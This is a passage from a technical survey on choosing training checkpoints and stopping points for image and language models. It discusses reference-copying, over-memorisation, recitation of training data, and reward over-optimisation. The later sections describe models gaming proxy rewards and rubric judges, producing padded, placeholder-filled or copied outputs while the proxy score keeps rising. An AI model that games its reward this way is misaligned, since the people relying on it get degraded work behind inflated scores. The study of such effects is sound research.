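| Generated face | Angle to reference | Angle to target | Copy-paste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near copy of the reference | 10° | 35° | 0.63 |
| Same person, new expression | 30° | 30° | 0 |
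| A different person | 80° | 80° | 0 |

The last row shows why the measure can't be used alone to select a checkpoint. A model that has not learned the person at all also gets a good score of zero, so the developer has to read the measure together with likeness to the target.

In *AnyPhoto*, Yuan (2026) evaluates on this benchmark and attributes the copying to the training data. If the reference face is always cut from the image the model is learning to reconstruct, the model learns to paste it back. Yuan's remedy is to swap in another photograph of the same person, with a probability that rises from zero to one half during training, and to blur or recolour the pasted face. The video models fit this explanation. Phantom learned from references and targets taken from different videos, whereas VACE and SkyReels-A2 learned from references cut from the target clip. These models also differ in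 architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training data.

A stricter test of identity does not catch copying. *FINER-PERSONALIZATION RANK* (Kilrain, Carlyn and colleagues, 2025) uses each generated picture as a search query in a gallery of about 100 real photographs, ten each of ten lookalikes, such as ten zebras. The score is high if the photographs of the right zebra rank at the top. This catches errors that plain similarity misses. One generated zebra had almost perfect CLIP and DINO similarity to its reference because the pose and background matched, but its stripes were wrong and its ranking score was low. Yet pictures with the subject pasted in also got almost perfect ranking scores, because a pasted subject has the right markings. The gallery contained no reference photographs, so using unseen photographs is not enough if the score measures only the subject's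 identity.

### When similarity becomes a training reward

Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train subject-driven models on such scores. Miao and colleagues did so in 2024 with RPO, and more recent studies often use GRPO, in which the model generates a group of pictures for one prompt. Each picture's advantage is the number of standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Training makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely.

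Huang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Synergy*, applied this to UNO with two rewards, DINO similarity for the subject and the learned preference model HPS-v3 for the prompt. When they simply added the two advantages, the result depended heavily on the weights:

| Training of UNO | DINO | CLIP-T | HPS-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.760 | 0.304 | 7.87 |
| Equal weights | 0.861 | 0.235 | 4.12 |
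| Prompt weighted 1.5 times | 0.801 | 0.298 | 7.56 |
| Customized-GRPO | 0.812 | 0.301 | 8.32 |

With equal weights, likeness rose by 0.101, but the fit to the prompt fell sharply. A developer who selected checkpoints by DINO alone would have picked this model from the four.

Huang and colleagues blame pictures on which the rewards disagree, which made up about half of the 3,600 they examined. Their method, Customized-GRPO, adds a term to the weighted sum:

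$$A = w_{\text{id}}A_{\text{id}} + w_{\text{prompt}}A_{\text{prompt}} + 0.5\tanh(A_{\text{id}}\,A_{\text{prompt}}),$$

with the sign of the last term reversed when neither advantage is positive. Take a near copy with an advantage of 1.5 for likeness and −1.3 for the prompt. With weights of one half, the plain sum is 0.1, so training slightly encourages the copy. The extra term is −0.48, which turns the total into −0.38. The method also shifts the weights during generation. The prompt gets 0.7 in the early denoising steps, which fix the layout, and 0.3 in the late ones, which add detail.

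HPS-v3 was one of the training rewards, so its rise to 8.32 is weak evidence of improvement, and CLIP-T did not improve. The human comparison is more convincing. Raters preferred Customized-GRPO to the original UNO by 54% to 21% for likeness, and by 50% to 22% for following the prompt and overall look.

Huang and colleagues also trained UNO with RPO, the method built on the λ-Harmonic reward, and got a DINO score of 0.852 but a CLIP-T of only 0.237. They conclude that RPO tends to overfit the reference. For this run, they describe RPO's training loss and preference pairs but do not mention checkpoint selection, which produced most of the improvement in Miao and colleagues' own experiment. The result is therefore probably weak evidence about RPO as a whole, though it is consistent with the view that RPO's loss alone does not prevent copying.

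Training on rewards can also reduce similarity to the reference photographs. In *Customized Text-to-Image Generation with Curriculum Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Tsinghua University, Zhou, Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on a few photographs of the subject, then trained it on a sum of several rewards, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The prompt and preference scores rose, but similarity to the photographs fell steadily. The scaling may have favoured the other rewards. The first stage may also have overfitted the model to the photographs, in which case some of the lost similarity was unwanted copying.

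Zhou and colleagues' solution, CurCustomizer, compares each reward with its own recent average and gives more weight to whichever is lagging. On DreamBench it beat DreamBooth on every automatic score, including CLIP-T (0.316 against 0.288) and DINO (0.661 against 0.632). All of these scores were also training rewards. In a separate study, 30 people ranked pictures made by six methods, and CurCustomizer had the best average rank (2.04, against 2.80 for the runner-up and 3.14 for DreamBooth).

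Neither study measured whether the subject keeps striking the same pose. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DivRL*, did. They divide a picture into a grid of patches and record how similar each patch is to every other, which gives a kind of map of the picture's layout. Their diversity measure, nSSM, is one minus the correlation between the maps of the generated picture and the reference, so it is low when the subject has the same pose and viewpoint. They trained FLUX.1 Kontext with GRPO on a likeness reward called VSM, on nSSM, and on both:

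| Training reward | DINO | nSSM from DINO features | CLIP-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 0.433 | 0.283 |
| Likeness only | 0.670 | 0.383 | 0.278 |
| Diversity only | 0.520 | 0.489 | 0.287 |
| Both | 0.600 | 0.453 | 0.279 |

Training for likeness alone made the layouts more like the reference's, even though VSM compares features meant to be insensitive to pose. Training for diversity alone reduced likeness, since a picture of a different subject also has a new layout.

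The combined method starts with diversity alone, then adds a penalty for pictures whose likeness falls below a threshold:

$$R = \begin{cases}\text{nSSM} & \text{if VSM} \ge 0.5,\\ \text{nSSM} - 5\,(0.5-\text{VSM})^2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A picture with an nSSM of 0.70 but a VSM of 0.30 scores 0.50, less than a more faithful picture with 0.60 on both. Extra likeness above the threshold does not raise the score, so there is no incentive to copy the reference. Weighted sums of the two rewards, by contrast, never improved both the share of faithful pictures and the diversity among them. The gain from the combined method is modest. The overlap between the outlines of the generated and reference subjects did not change, and the fit to the prompt fell slightly.

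### What a selection score for reference images needs

These studies used their scores to train models or compare finished ones, so applying their lessons to checkpoints takes some inference. The first lesson is to compare pictures with a target that the model has not seen. For the dog, this could be a photograph taken in a park and kept out of training. The developer prompts each checkpoint with a description of the park scene, then measures how similar the output is to that photograph and to the five on the sofa. A checkpoint that copies will be much closer to the five than to the park photograph. The video study is the best evidence for this approach. Kilrain and colleagues' copy-pasted pictures received high ranking scores, which shows why a target that is a separate file but otherwise closely resembles the references is not enough.

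Masking the background takes less work, and it removes the sofa from the comparison. Huang and colleagues had three annotators rate 200 pictures for likeness. DINO similarity had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the ratings, and cutting out the subject first raised the correlation to 0.75. CLIP similarity had a correlation of 0.48. An encoder trained to tell individuals apart may not need the mask, since Kilrain and colleagues' specialised encoders gave nearly the same results when backgrounds were removed from real photographs. But a mask doesn't stop a model from copying the pose or ignoring the rest of the prompt. When Huang and colleagues doubled the weight of their extra term, training with the masked reward raised DINO to 0.858 and lowered HPS-v3 to 6.73.

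A diversity term can distinguish between checkpoints with similar likeness scores. Voronov and colleagues measured how much pictures for the same prompt differ. For DreamBooth-LoRA, this diversity fell from 0.632 after a fixed 367 steps to 0.565 after 1,000, while the DINO likeness score rose only from 0.711 to 0.721. Selecting on likeness alone would narrowly favour the longer run, losing variety for almost no gain. Shpitzer, Chechik and Schwartz (2025), in *Single Image Iterative Subject-driven Generation and Editing*, found a similar trade-off with a single photograph per subject. On SDXL-Turbo, DreamBooth had a DINO score of 0.58 against 0.48 for their own method, but less than half the diversity and a lower CLIP-T. On FLUX Schnell, DreamBooth was worse on all three measures, so low diversity doesn't always come with high likeness.

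Variety between outputs is different from distance from the reference, and a developer may need both. A model that always draws the dog in the same new pose scores well on nSSM and badly on Voronov and colleagues' measure. Either measure can also reward pictures of the wrong dog, so a threshold on likeness seems safer than a weighted sum. The developer can discard the checkpoints that have not learned the dog, then choose among the rest by prompt fit and diversity. But if the developer sets the threshold too high, only the checkpoints that copy the reference will pass.

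## Experiments: choosing checkpoints of language models trained on examples

Developers who fine-tune language models on written demonstrations usually have enough of them to hold some back and compute a validation loss. OpenAI found in 2022 that stopping when this loss started to rise ended training far too early.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Validation loss began to rise after one epoch, but human ratings and scores from a learned reward model kept improving with more epochs. OpenAI therefore chose the final supervised model by its reward model score on validation prompts.

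The reward model had learned from people's rankings of four to nine answers to the same prompt. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},$$

so a lead of 1 means 73%. Reward models trained on four fifths of the labellers predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward model was nearly as good a guide to a stranger's taste as another labeller would be.

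Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, had the same problem with far less data. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 demonstrations for 15 epochs. Perplexity (the exponential of the NLL) rose on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange answers, but so did the helpfulness grades that ChatGPT gave the model's own answers. Without an automatic score they trusted, they picked checkpoints by hand, using 50 held-out prompts, and settled on ones between the fifth and tenth epochs.

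Both cases are good evidence that the checkpoint with the lowest loss comes too early, but much weaker evidence that choosing a checkpoint carefully beats keeping the last one.

### Why loss can rise while answers improve

A demonstration is one good answer among many, and the loss depends only on how probable the model makes that one. Suppose that at some point in an answer there are two equally good ways to continue and one wrong way, and that held-out demonstrations use each good one half the time:

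| Checkpoint | Good continuation A | Good continuation B | Wrong continuation | Average NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 45% | 35% | 20% | 0.92 |
| Later | 95% | 4% | 1% | 1.64 |

The later checkpoint makes errors one twentieth as often, but its loss is 77% higher because it gives continuation B so little probability. With greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable token, both checkpoints produce A despite the difference in loss.

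Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, trace this to the gradient of the loss. Let $z_j$ be the raw score that the network gives token $j$, $p_j$ the resulting probability and $y$ the token in the demonstration. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \mathbf{1}[j = y].$$

Each training step raises the score of the demonstrated token and lowers the score of every alternative, including the valid ones. After many passes over the examples, the model assigns very high probability to one route. It then assigns very low probability to a held-out answer that takes another valid route, so perplexity rises sharply.

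### When loss is still a good guide

Early in training, the model is still learning what a good answer looks like, so A and B should gain probability together and a lower loss should mean better answers. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) reports both parts of this pattern on four commercial tasks.

They first trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on each task for a single epoch, varying the learning rate and batch size. For a given model and training method, runs with lower loss generally got better scores from the task's judge, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. Then they trained for one, two, four and eight epochs on 5,000 examples. Validation loss was lowest at about two epochs, and by the eighth it had risen by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks, but the judged score held steady or improved. The single-epoch runs probably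 differ mainly in how much the model has learned, while the longer runs differ in how far it has narrowed to one way of answering.

The judge's preference for eight epochs is somewhat suspect. A model had written the training answers, redrafting each one until it passed the task's own evaluation, so the judge was rewarding qualities already present in the data. O'Neill and colleagues therefore also ran IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Scores fell with more epochs in about half the cases. On a customer-support task, for example, Qwen3-8B's score dropped from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight.

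This is probably the closest language-model parallel to the sofa example, since the model does its trained task well but follows other prompts less. A developer who chose checkpoints by the task judge's scores could easily keep the eight-epoch model. Stopping at the lowest loss would have avoided most of the extra damage, although the loss does not measure that damage.

How well loss ranks models also depends on the held-out text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), on pretraining a large language model, compares rankings of models by loss and by average benchmark score. The two rankings agreed only 42% of the time when the loss was measured on held-out training documents, but 87% with selected web pages and 93% with benchmark text. Selected code gave 94%, but this figure is inflated because the developers had picked those code datasets for their agreement with programming benchmarks.

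LIMA measured perplexity only on text from Stack Exchange, the source of only 400 of its 1,000 training examples, so perplexity on other text might have ranked its checkpoints better. But better text probably wouldn't solve the whole problem, because O'Neill and colleagues measured losses on the same tasks as the training data, and those losses still failed as a guide for choosing checkpoints after two epochs.

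### Picking a checkpoint or keeping the last one

Chang and colleagues ran the most careful test of whether choosing a checkpoint is worth the trouble. They ask three questions that other studies tend to run together:

- Does more validation data lead to a better choice?
- Does a given signal choose better than NLL?
- Does it choose better than simply keeping the last checkpoint?

The main collection has 75 completed training runs in 24 configurations, each a combination of model, task and training settings, usually repeated with three random seeds. The models have 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and each run used roughly 2,700 examples of mathematics or commonsense questions. Saving every 25 steps gave 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints per run. The best and worst checkpoints of a run typically differed by 3.5 percentage points in accuracy, so there seemed to be plenty to gain from choosing well.

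The experiments used three signals to select checkpoints. Generated accuracy is the share of validation questions for which the checkpoint writes the correct final answer. Checkpoint agreement scores each checkpoint, without using the correct answers, by how often it gives the most common answer among the run's checkpoints, so an error that most checkpoints share raises their scores. The third signal is the NLL of the written solutions.

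Chang and colleagues did not test a learned reward, so accuracy and agreement serve as substitutes for one here. A preference model could do better than these measures because a graded score gives more information per question than a right-or-wrong result, but its own errors could also make it do worse.

The table shows differences in accuracy, in percentage points, on test questions not used for selection, with 95% intervals in brackets. The "More data" column shows the effect of increasing the number of validation questions from 32 to about 310 in mathematics and to 1,024 in commonsense. The other two columns use the full validation set.

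| Task and signal | Gain from more data | Gain over NLL | Gain over last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accuracy | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Mathematics, agreement | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| Mathematics, NLL | +0.05 (−0.05 to 0.14) | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |
| Commonsense, accuracy | +0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
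| Commonsense, agreement | +0.27 (0.17 to 0.37) | +1.08 (0.50 to 1.50) | +0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |
| Commonsense, NLL | +0.42 (−0.22 to 1.13) | – | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

The mathematics rows come from 60 existing runs. For commonsense, Chang and colleagues trained 12 new runs and decided on the analysis beforehand, which makes the matching pattern more convincing.

Across all 75 original runs, selecting checkpoints by NLL gave scores 0.76 points lower than keeping the last checkpoint (−1.32 to −0.22). In mathematics, using ten times as much validation data barely helped, as one would expect if the problem is NLL itself rather than noise in estimating it.

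Selecting checkpoints by their generated answers clearly beat selecting by NLL, but mostly because NLL selection performed so badly. When accuracy was measured on 32 mathematics questions, the selected checkpoints scored 0.31 points below the last one. With the full set, they scored 0.01 points above it, so the extra questions mainly removed the harm caused by noisy selection. Selecting by accuracy beat the last checkpoint in 9 of the 19 mathematics configurations and did worse in the other 10. In the table's four comparisons between selection by generated answers and the last checkpoint, the intervals are compatible with a real gain, but probably not one of more than about 0.4 points. A further test with 1,024 distinct school mathematics problems was largely inconclusive, with selection by accuracy scoring 0.35 points above the last checkpoint and an interval from −0.36 to 1.34.

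Chang and colleagues split the test questions in half 200 times, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half and then scored it on both. Its lead over the last checkpoint shrank from 1.33 points on the half used for selection to 0.05 on the unseen half, so nearly all of the apparent gain was selection bias, which a developer could easily mistake for real improvement. Agreement showed a smaller version of the same effect, with a gain of 0.28 points on the half used for selection and a loss of 0.03 on the other.

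Larger searches have the same problem. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) tests AI models on improving a system through repeated attempts, each scored on validation tasks. GPT-6-Astra had the best validation score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, but scored 13.5% on the test tasks, compared with 22.4% for Kimi-K3.

The learning rate is probably one reason the last checkpoint is hard to beat. Chang and colleagues lowered it steadily to the end of each run, so earlier checkpoints come from a stage when training was still making large changes to the weights. O'Neill and colleagues tried one eight-epoch run without this decay. Its validation loss was about the same as with decay (0.13 against 0.14), but its IFEval score was 0.15 instead of 0.39. If the effect holds beyond this single run, the epoch-three checkpoint of a long run is not equivalent to a finished three-epoch run, and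 a developer who learns that three epochs are enough may do better to train again with a shorter schedule.

The other likely reason is that overtraining did little harm on these tests. In Miao and colleagues' image experiments, the last checkpoint was a weak baseline because it had started to copy the photographs. Chang and colleagues tested their models on questions similar to the training questions, which a language model can answer correctly even if it has memorised a lot.

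### Memorising without losing accuracy

Ruan and colleagues use the term over-memorisation for when a model's perplexity on held-out answers is high but its accuracy stays good. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and compared the checkpoints after three and ten epochs. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, was 75.6% after three epochs and 76.4% after ten, a difference well within chance. Perplexity was about four and a half times as high after ten epochs as after three.

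The later checkpoint was worse in ways that this accuracy score could not reveal:

- On six mathematics tests from other sources, accuracy fell by about 2 points on average.
- When Ruan and colleagues added a neutral opening to the answer, such as a sentence about working through the problem together, the later checkpoint averaged 72.4% and the earlier one 74.1%.
- When each model could make three or more attempts per question, the later checkpoint was less likely to get at least one right, because its attempts were more alike.
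- A simple attack that uses the loss to tell training examples from unseen ones ranked a random pair correctly 72% of the time, up from 58.5%.

The drop in scores on other tests is the least certain of these results. About half of it comes from one multiple-choice test with four options, on which both checkpoints scored below 18%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the models may have been failing to answer in the right format. The evidence for the loss of variety is stronger, because the loss also appeared in Mistral and Gemma models and by two measures.

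Ruan and colleagues then compared two selection signals. LoRA and PiSSA, two methods that train only small added matrices, gave different answers:

| Method | Signal | Epoch kept | Accuracy, similar tests | Accuracy, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Validation perplexity | 2 | 51.70 | 70.56 |
| LoRA | Validation accuracy | 9 | 53.00 | 67.88 |
| PiSSA | Validation perplexity | 2 | 48.45 | 65.46 |
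| PiSSA | Validation accuracy | 10 | 51.40 | 65.52 |

With LoRA, the checkpoint chosen by validation accuracy scored 1.3 points higher on familiar tests than the one chosen by perplexity, but 2.7 points lower on the others. With PiSSA, the checkpoint chosen by perplexity scored 3 points lower on familiar tests and no higher on the others. So choosing the checkpoint with the lowest perplexity doesn't reliably prevent over-memorisation either. Ruan and colleagues suggest choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy among those whose perplexity stays within a certain range.

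Averaging the weight changes from epochs three and ten avoids having to choose between the two checkpoints. The averaged model needed no further training, scored 78.5% on GSM8K, and had a higher average on the other tests than either checkpoint. But the method has to outperform single checkpoints on more than one model before anyone relies on it.

An experiment by Ruan and colleagues comes close to testing whether a reward would have detected the over-memorisation. They fine-tuned the same base model on 10,000 general instructions and had GPT-4o compare its answers with a fixed set of rival answers. Between epochs three and ten, perplexity rose from 3.2 to 21.9, while the win rate, adjusted for answer length, went from 10.3% to 10.8%, peaking at 11.6% after six epochs. A developer selecting checkpoints by win rate would keep the one from epoch six, whose perplexity was already more than twice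 the minimum.

Averaging the reward over one answer per ordinary prompt is therefore likely to miss the problem. The developer could detect it by scoring several answers per prompt, rewording the prompts slightly or adding prompts from a different source. But gaps of about 2 points are hard to detect with fewer than about a thousand questions, so the developer would have to generate and score many answers.

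### Stopping when the model begins to recite

Over-memorisation concerns how a model handles new questions, but a developer with private or copyrighted training data may care more about whether the model can recite that data. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) measured such recitation in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, using models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters fine-tuned on up to 5,000 examples for up to eight epochs.

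They prompted each model with 12, 16 or 20 tokens from a training example and counted the passage as memorised if the model wrote the next 20 tokens exactly. Memorisation grew fastest in the first few epochs, often well before validation perplexity or task performance reached its best value. Stopping at either point was therefore too late to prevent much of this memorisation.

An earlier warning sign was the proportion of four- to six-token sequences that the model's continuation shared with the real one. A 20-token passage contains 48 such sequences. If a model reproduces the first ten tokens and then departs from the text completely, it matches 18 of them and scores about 38%, although the passage does not yet count as memorised. One epoch before a model memorised a passage, that passage usually scored clearly higher than passages the model never memorised.

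After trying several thresholds, Slack and Al Moubayed stopped training once the average score on the training examples passed 20%. They compared this with two changes to the training loss. One penalises the model for being far more confident about a short sequence than the original model was. The other, called Goldfish loss, leaves some tokens out of the loss so that the model does not learn whole passages. Averaged over the six models in their main comparison, the results were:

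| Method | Passages memorised | Shortfall from best task performance |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.4% | – |
| Stopping at a score of 20% | 8.3% | 7.8 |
| Penalty on short sequences | 5.5% | 5.0 |
| Goldfish loss | 6.1% | 5.2 |

Stopping early more than halved recitation, but the shortfall of 7.8 is large, and Slack and Al Moubayed seem to understate it when they call it minimal. Both changes to the loss function reduced recitation further and left a smaller shortfall. This makes sense, because stopping ends all learning, useful or not, while a penalty can target the recitation. A drawback of the short-sequence penalty is that the original model must run alongside the one in training.

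In Slack and Al Moubayed's experiments, selecting checkpoints by task performance led to less recitation than selecting by perplexity, whereas Ruan and colleagues found that accuracy favoured the later checkpoint. The tasks may explain the difference. Slack and Al Moubayed included many short tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review, that a pretrained model can nearly do already, so performance peaks early. Performance on multi-step mathematics keeps improving for longer. A developer therefore can't assume that selecting by task performance will limit memorisation.

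A reward measured on held-out prompts does not directly detect recitation. In the image case, a prompt for the dog on the Moon exposes a model that copies, because the sofa appears in the Moon image too. A language model that can recite a customer's letter may never do so when someone asks it to summarise a news story. If a held-out prompt closely resembles a training prompt, a recited answer could even earn a high reward, since the demonstrations are good answers. To detect recitation, the developer has to prompt the model with the training examples. The developer could then set a limit on the short-sequence score and choose the checkpoint with the highest reward among those below it.

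### The best start for reinforcement learning

Developers often train a supervised model further with reinforcement learning, so a checkpoint's own answers may matter less than how well it performs after that training. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, fine-tuned models on worked mathematics solutions, varying the number of examples and epochs. They then trained each model with GRPO on problems whose answers can be checked by a rule.

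The model with the best score before reinforcement learning was often not the best one afterwards. For Mistral-NeMo-12B, the score before reinforcement learning kept rising for four epochs of fine-tuning, but the score after reinforcement learning stopped improving at two. For Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning raised the score before reinforcement learning well above the base model's, but lowered the score after reinforcement learning.

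GRPO compares several answers to the same question, so it can learn nothing from a question that the model always gets wrong. This makes it useful to know Pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. If a developer generates $n$ answers to a question and $c$ are right, the estimate is

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over questions. Suppose one model always solves 60 of 100 questions and never solves the rest, while another solves 90 of them half the time. The first has the better average accuracy, 60% against 45%. But its Pass@64 is still 60%, while the other's is almost 90%, so reinforcement learning has far more to work with.

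Kang and colleagues measured how well three quantities, taken before reinforcement learning, predicted the order of the models after it. The table gives rank correlations:

| Measured before reinforcement learning | Llama3-8B | Mistral-NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Held-out loss predicts how well a model will perform after reinforcement learning, even though it is a poor measure of the model's current answers. The earlier example with two good continuations suggests why. The later checkpoint wrote better answers but had almost stopped producing continuation B, and reinforcement learning needs such alternatives to explore. Held-out loss could not fairly compare models trained on different datasets, but Pass@64 still predicted their order after reinforcement learning, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.98.

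Kang and colleagues suggest first discarding any model with both lower accuracy and higher loss than another, then ranking the rest by Pass@$k$. This takes little compute compared with reinforcement learning runs that took up to five days each, although they generated 256 answers per question to measure Pass@$k$. Their candidates were mostly separate training runs rather than checkpoints of one run, and all the tasks were mathematical, so applying the advice to checkpoint selection requires a small extrapolation.

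## Experiments: stopping when the model is trained on the reward itself

When a model learns from demonstrations, it isn't trained on the reward, so the reward provides a separate check on its outputs. Reinforcement learning trains the model to raise the reward, so a rising reward shows that training is working but not that the outputs are getting better. A patience rule based on that reward may never stop the run, and the highest-scoring checkpoint will usually be a late one. The developer needs a second score that the model isn't trained on to see when quality peaks.

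### A model in place of human judges

Human judgement would be the best second score, but measuring it at many points in many runs takes a huge number of comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. This model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. It labelled the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and they used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model against a proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores. The gold score was the true score by construction, because the proxies were trained on the gold model's labels.

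They measured how far training had moved the model by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $R$ is the gain over the starting model. Here $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors drag the gold reward down, and has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in the KL penalty. The slope of the curve is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, so the gold reward peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$:

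| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

The stopping point does not have to be exact. In this example, stopping at $d = 2$ keeps 96% of the peak reward, and stopping at $d = 4$ keeps 90%. But a developer who never stops loses the entire gain, because the gold reward returns to its starting level at 2.72 times the distance of the peak, whatever the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Without a KL penalty, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so the formula implies that a run that peaks at step 1,000 loses all its gains by about step 2,700.

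The proxy reward gave no warning of this. It kept rising, roughly in line with $d$, while the gold reward fell.

With a better proxy, the gold reward peaks at a higher KL divergence. Larger proxies had a lower $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$. If $\beta$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example, the peak moves from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20, and the peak reward rises from 1.36 to 1.79. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons did much better than making four passes over the same ones, which was no better than one pass. The size of the language model made surprisingly little difference. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold reward at almost the same KL divergence.

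If the gold reward and the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, the gold reward would still rise with the proxy, so such errors cannot explain the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the model moving away from the kind of answer the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after extra words stop helping, a defect shared by the reward that overrates copies of the sofa.

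The gold model is also the weak point of the design, because it and the proxies all came from the GPT-3 family, and Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may make correlated errors. If they do, the gold reward could keep rising after people had begun to prefer answers from earlier in training. The experiment also leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what they want.

### A penalty that works like a stopping rule

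Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off earlier on the same curve, much as early stopping would. It raised the proxy reward at a given distance but not the gold reward, so the proxy became more misleading.

They caution that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update can move the model from its recent versions, so even the runs without a KL penalty were somewhat constrained. If the result holds more widely, though, a developer who uses a KL penalty still has to find a stopping point. The developer also has to choose the penalty's strength, which requires a second score, just as choosing a stopping point does.

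The same curve fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold reward and found that the curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting the objective for answer length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

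An alternative to stopping is to collect new labels as the model changes. If training covers the same distance in $k$ stages, each with a fresh proxy, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gold reward of $\beta d\log k$. At the peak in the example, four stages would raise the gold reward from 1.36 to 3.24. This extrapolation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same at every stage. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier work often took the proxy as given, without examining how far its preference data could support training. The paper treats the distance and the amount of data as separate budgets.

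### The same pattern in 2026

The models in those experiments are now outdated, but the pattern still appears in newer work. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found it in training on rubrics, a common approach for tasks such as medical advice where no rule can check the answer. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, some specific and some as general as "well-organized". A judge model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share met.

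They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, each model answered prompts from a separate benchmark, and both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers. Sonnet's grades served as the gold score. Sonnet cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini, so they could afford it for periodic checks but not for training.

In the medical run of the 8-billion-parameter model, both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. In the science run, the gold score fell more steeply, from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600.

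A constant error in the gold judge can't produce this shape, but errors that changed during training could, so Yang and colleagues looked at the answers. The late ones consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in the science run every late answer reached the length limit. This makes it much more likely that the answers really had got worse.

Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, leaves a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every step, so that no trick for satisfying one criterion pays off every time. The table gives gold scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

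| Criteria left out | Medical, best | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Most of dropout's benefit comes after the peak. For a developer who can use the gold judge, the more useful comparison is between the ordinary run's best checkpoint and the dropout runs' late checkpoints. The ordinary run's best checkpoint scores higher on both tasks, by about 10 points in science. Selection bias inflates its score somewhat, but is very unlikely to account for 10 points. So in these runs, stopping at the right time helped more than dropout. Dropout still complements early stopping because it reduces the loss in quality from stopping too late, which helps when gold evaluations are infrequent.

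Another method, POW3R, gives more weight to the criteria that best separate a group of answers. Its best medical checkpoint scored 31.0%, about the same as the others, but it averaged only 27.0% over steps 400 to 600. Yang and colleagues suggest POW3R may have put extra pressure on the criteria the model was learning to exploit.

### Stopping with a known margin of error

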